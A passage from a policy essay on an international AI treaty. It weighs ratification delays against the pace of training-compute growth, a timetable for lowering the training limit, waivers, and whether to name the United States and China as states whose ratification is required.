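Governments ratify treaties about as fast as they did in the 1960s, while AI changes much faster. The table shows what present trends would produce in the time each of three earlier treaties took to enter into force. The second growth column uses an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year as methods improve.

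| Treaty | Time to entry into force | Growth in the largest training runs | Fall in operations needed for the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 6 months | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | 15 times | 6 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years 3 months | 900 times | 100 times |

The last row is not a forecast. Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips partly because leading developers have been taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI expects that to become harder within a few years, after which the growth of training would depend more directly on chip production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the increase over four years and three months would still be about 50-fold.

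Even one of the shorter delays, twenty months, is nearly three times China's present lag behind the United States. If a limit of 10²⁷ operations took effect after twenty months, a training run within the limit could produce a system that would have needed about 6 × 10²⁷ operations when governments signed. Companies could also finish runs above the limit during the delay and keep the results.

Drafters could write a timetable for lowering the limit into the treaty, for example halving it every nine months from the day of signature, so that legislatures would approve all the cuts at once. If the monitoring body could lower the limit while ratifications come in, legislatures that had approved one figure could object to being bound by another. The test ban also shows how hard it is to change a text before it is in force. Nine months is close to the halving time implied by a threefold improvement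 each year, but members would want to stop the cuts if Part II's restrictions slowed that improvement.

The pace also affects how soon a waiver should become available. In the bargaining example, a holdout that would gain from joining was better off joining at once if it would lose more than a quarter of the treaty's value by waiting. For a weapon that changes slowly, losing that much might take years. For AI, a twelve-month wait may be enough, because a training limit that starts a year late comes after a fivefold increase. Twelve months is a guess, but the three years that the test ban's signatories had to wait for their first conference would clearly be too long.

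Provisional application would be more useful for an AI treaty than it was for the test ban, for the same reason. It can begin on the day of signature, while ratifications of even a mild agreement like the Council of Europe's AI convention have taken years to collect.

### For and against naming the rivals

The best argument for naming the United States and China is that neither will accept a limit that leaves the other free. Russia's negotiator later gave much the same reason for the test-ban treaty's list of 44 states. With a named-state clause, either country could ratify first without being bound alone. China, for example, could ratify in January and have no obligation to stop training until the United States ratified too. Without the clause, each government would wait for the other.

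A government can get most of this protection without a clause, though. The Senate could approve the treaty on condition that the president not deposit the ratification until China was ready to deposit its own. And while naming states removes a reason not to go first, a government that sees little gain in ratifying may still hold back. China has had the same protection under the test ban for thirty years and still hasn't ratified.

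The case against naming states is that one refusal stops everything, as India's did. This matters less for the training limit, because if either rival refused, it could make the limit pointless for the others, and the clause would mostly be blocking something of little value. The objection is much stronger against a clause that covers the whole treaty, because the register, the incident warnings and the monitoring body would be worth having even without both rivals. The treaty is therefore divided in two.

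Naming a state can also provoke its opposition, as it probably did when India blocked the test-ban treaty in Geneva. The United States and China would have less reason to object if they had helped write the clause and agreed to be named in it, so drafters of an AI treaty should leave the names blank until both governments have accepted them. A later Senate or a new Chinese leadership could still reject the treaty, and American senators might well object to a text in which China's decision determined when American companies had to stop.

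If only two states are essential and both are willing, they could sign a bilateral agreement first. Under the default rule of treaty law, this would protect each of them as a named-state clause does, without giving any third government a veto. The two states could also change the limit quickly. The treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to reduce long-range nuclear weapons worked this way. But a two-party treaty can still fail. Wasil and colleagues note that START II, the second of these treaties, never entered into force because the two parties disagreed.

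A bilateral agreement would be weaker in other respects. Other governments would have had no part in writing it and might resent being asked to follow it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the two countries alone would hold for only a couple of years.

The obvious answer is to let other states join once the agreement is in force. The three powers that wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did something similar. They could tolerate France and China staying out because a few French or Chinese tests did not cancel the value of stopping their own. A single outsider training very large AI systems might cancel the value of an AI treaty. But that outsider would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and as long as TSMC makes nearly all of them, the members would have a way to stop it that nobody had against France or China in 1963.
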